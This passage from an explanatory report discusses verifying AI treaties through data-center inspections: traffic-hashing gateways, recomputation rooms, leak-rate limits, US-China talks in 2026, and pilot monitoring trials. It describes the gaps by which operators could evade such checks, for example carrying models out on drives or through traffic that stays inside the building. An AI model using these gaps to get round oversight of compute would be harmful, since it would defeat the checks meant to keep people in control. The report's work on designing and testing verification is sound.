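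Starting with inference is the better plan for the first year or two, because the checks are simpler and inspectors could improve them on working equipment. But this doesn't justify neglecting the verification of training, which is expected to resume under Plan A. Without a way to verify it, governments would have to choose between extending the halt and trusting each other.

### How much the inspectors would learn

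Each check that gives the verifier more assurance may also reveal more of what the operator wants to keep secret. A chip count reveals a country's computing capacity. Hourly power readings would also show when the chips are busy, and recomputation would put the model's weights and users' questions on the verifier's equipment.

Several designs try to let a verifier check a data center's workloads without exposing confidential information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway on the link between a data center and the outside world. The gateway would store timestamped hashes of all the traffic, and the operator would later have to show that its declared jobs matched those records. The verifier would not need to read the traffic routinely. But the gateway would not record traffic that stayed inside the building, and someone could carry a finished model out on a drive.

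Recomputation needs more than hashes because someone has to rerun the original job. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which each side supplies computers it trusts, and the results are compared inside a controlled environment. Neither side has to trust the other's digital equipment, but both must be able to inspect some analog parts and the physical barriers.

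*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets the standard that inspectors should be very likely to catch any evasion large enough to matter, and that their equipment should not make the data center less secure. Detection is the easier requirement to meet, because a verifier can miss a few false records and still catch a run that needs thousands of them. Security leaves less room for error, since a single leak can be enough to breach it.

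If the controlled room leaked 1,000 bits a second, stealing the 400 gigabytes of weights from the earlier example would take about a century, but a 30-kilobyte description of a new training method would get out in four minutes. A limit on outgoing data can therefore protect the model while doing little to protect the ideas behind it. The copies in the room would also have to be destroyed after each check, and the verifier's equipment would have to leave with nothing in memory.

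Routine checks might need only a pass or fail result, like the "go/no-go" test in a cascade hall, but after an alarm an operator may have to reveal real code to clear itself. The agreement could offer alternatives, such as letting inspectors sample different records or switching off the chips in question. Inspectors would have to accept that some operators will switch off the chips to protect a lawful secret.

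Another answer is to keep fewer secrets. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that open research would let people discover what is dangerous and stop doing it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training in 2020, so greater openness would partly be a return to earlier practice. If rivals already knew how a model worked, recomputation would expose less. But published methods would also help a state with a hidden data center, and no government is likely to publish its military work.

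### Official commitments and trials in late 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to inspect each other's data centers. The two governments announced a dialogue after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Their official statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a further meeting in or by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while China's State Council wrote "AI".

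On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him as saying he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release. The incident channel could help them discuss a suspicious reading quickly, but neither side has agreed to let the other take readings. Nautilus reported in October that both governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

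Leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo Design. The request did not include a promise to accept inspectors. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes audits, software records, hardware checks and whistleblower protections as possible methods, but does not commit any country to using them.

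Engineers have started small trials. Amodo is building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s, using the method that Karvonen and colleagues developed. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which should make its results more useful than a demonstration by the builder. The descriptions of both projects come from Amodo, which is building the first system.

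Much of the equipment remains unfinished. Taps on optical cables divert some of the light, and Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, says it is unclear whether the remaining signal would need amplification. He wants a demonstration that converts existing servers to inference-only use first. *Fides*, an open-source test project, reports that Amodo graded 17 areas of work needed for its approach and found only four active. (The reported grades add up to 18, so some categories may overlap.)

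The field is also small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop of about 40 people that the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, initiated to plan verification for AI treaties. A broader meeting on trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew more than 100 researchers and engineers in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. Baker and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to pay for more research, companies to volunteer for pilot programs, and intelligence agencies to help attack the verification designs before anyone relies on them.
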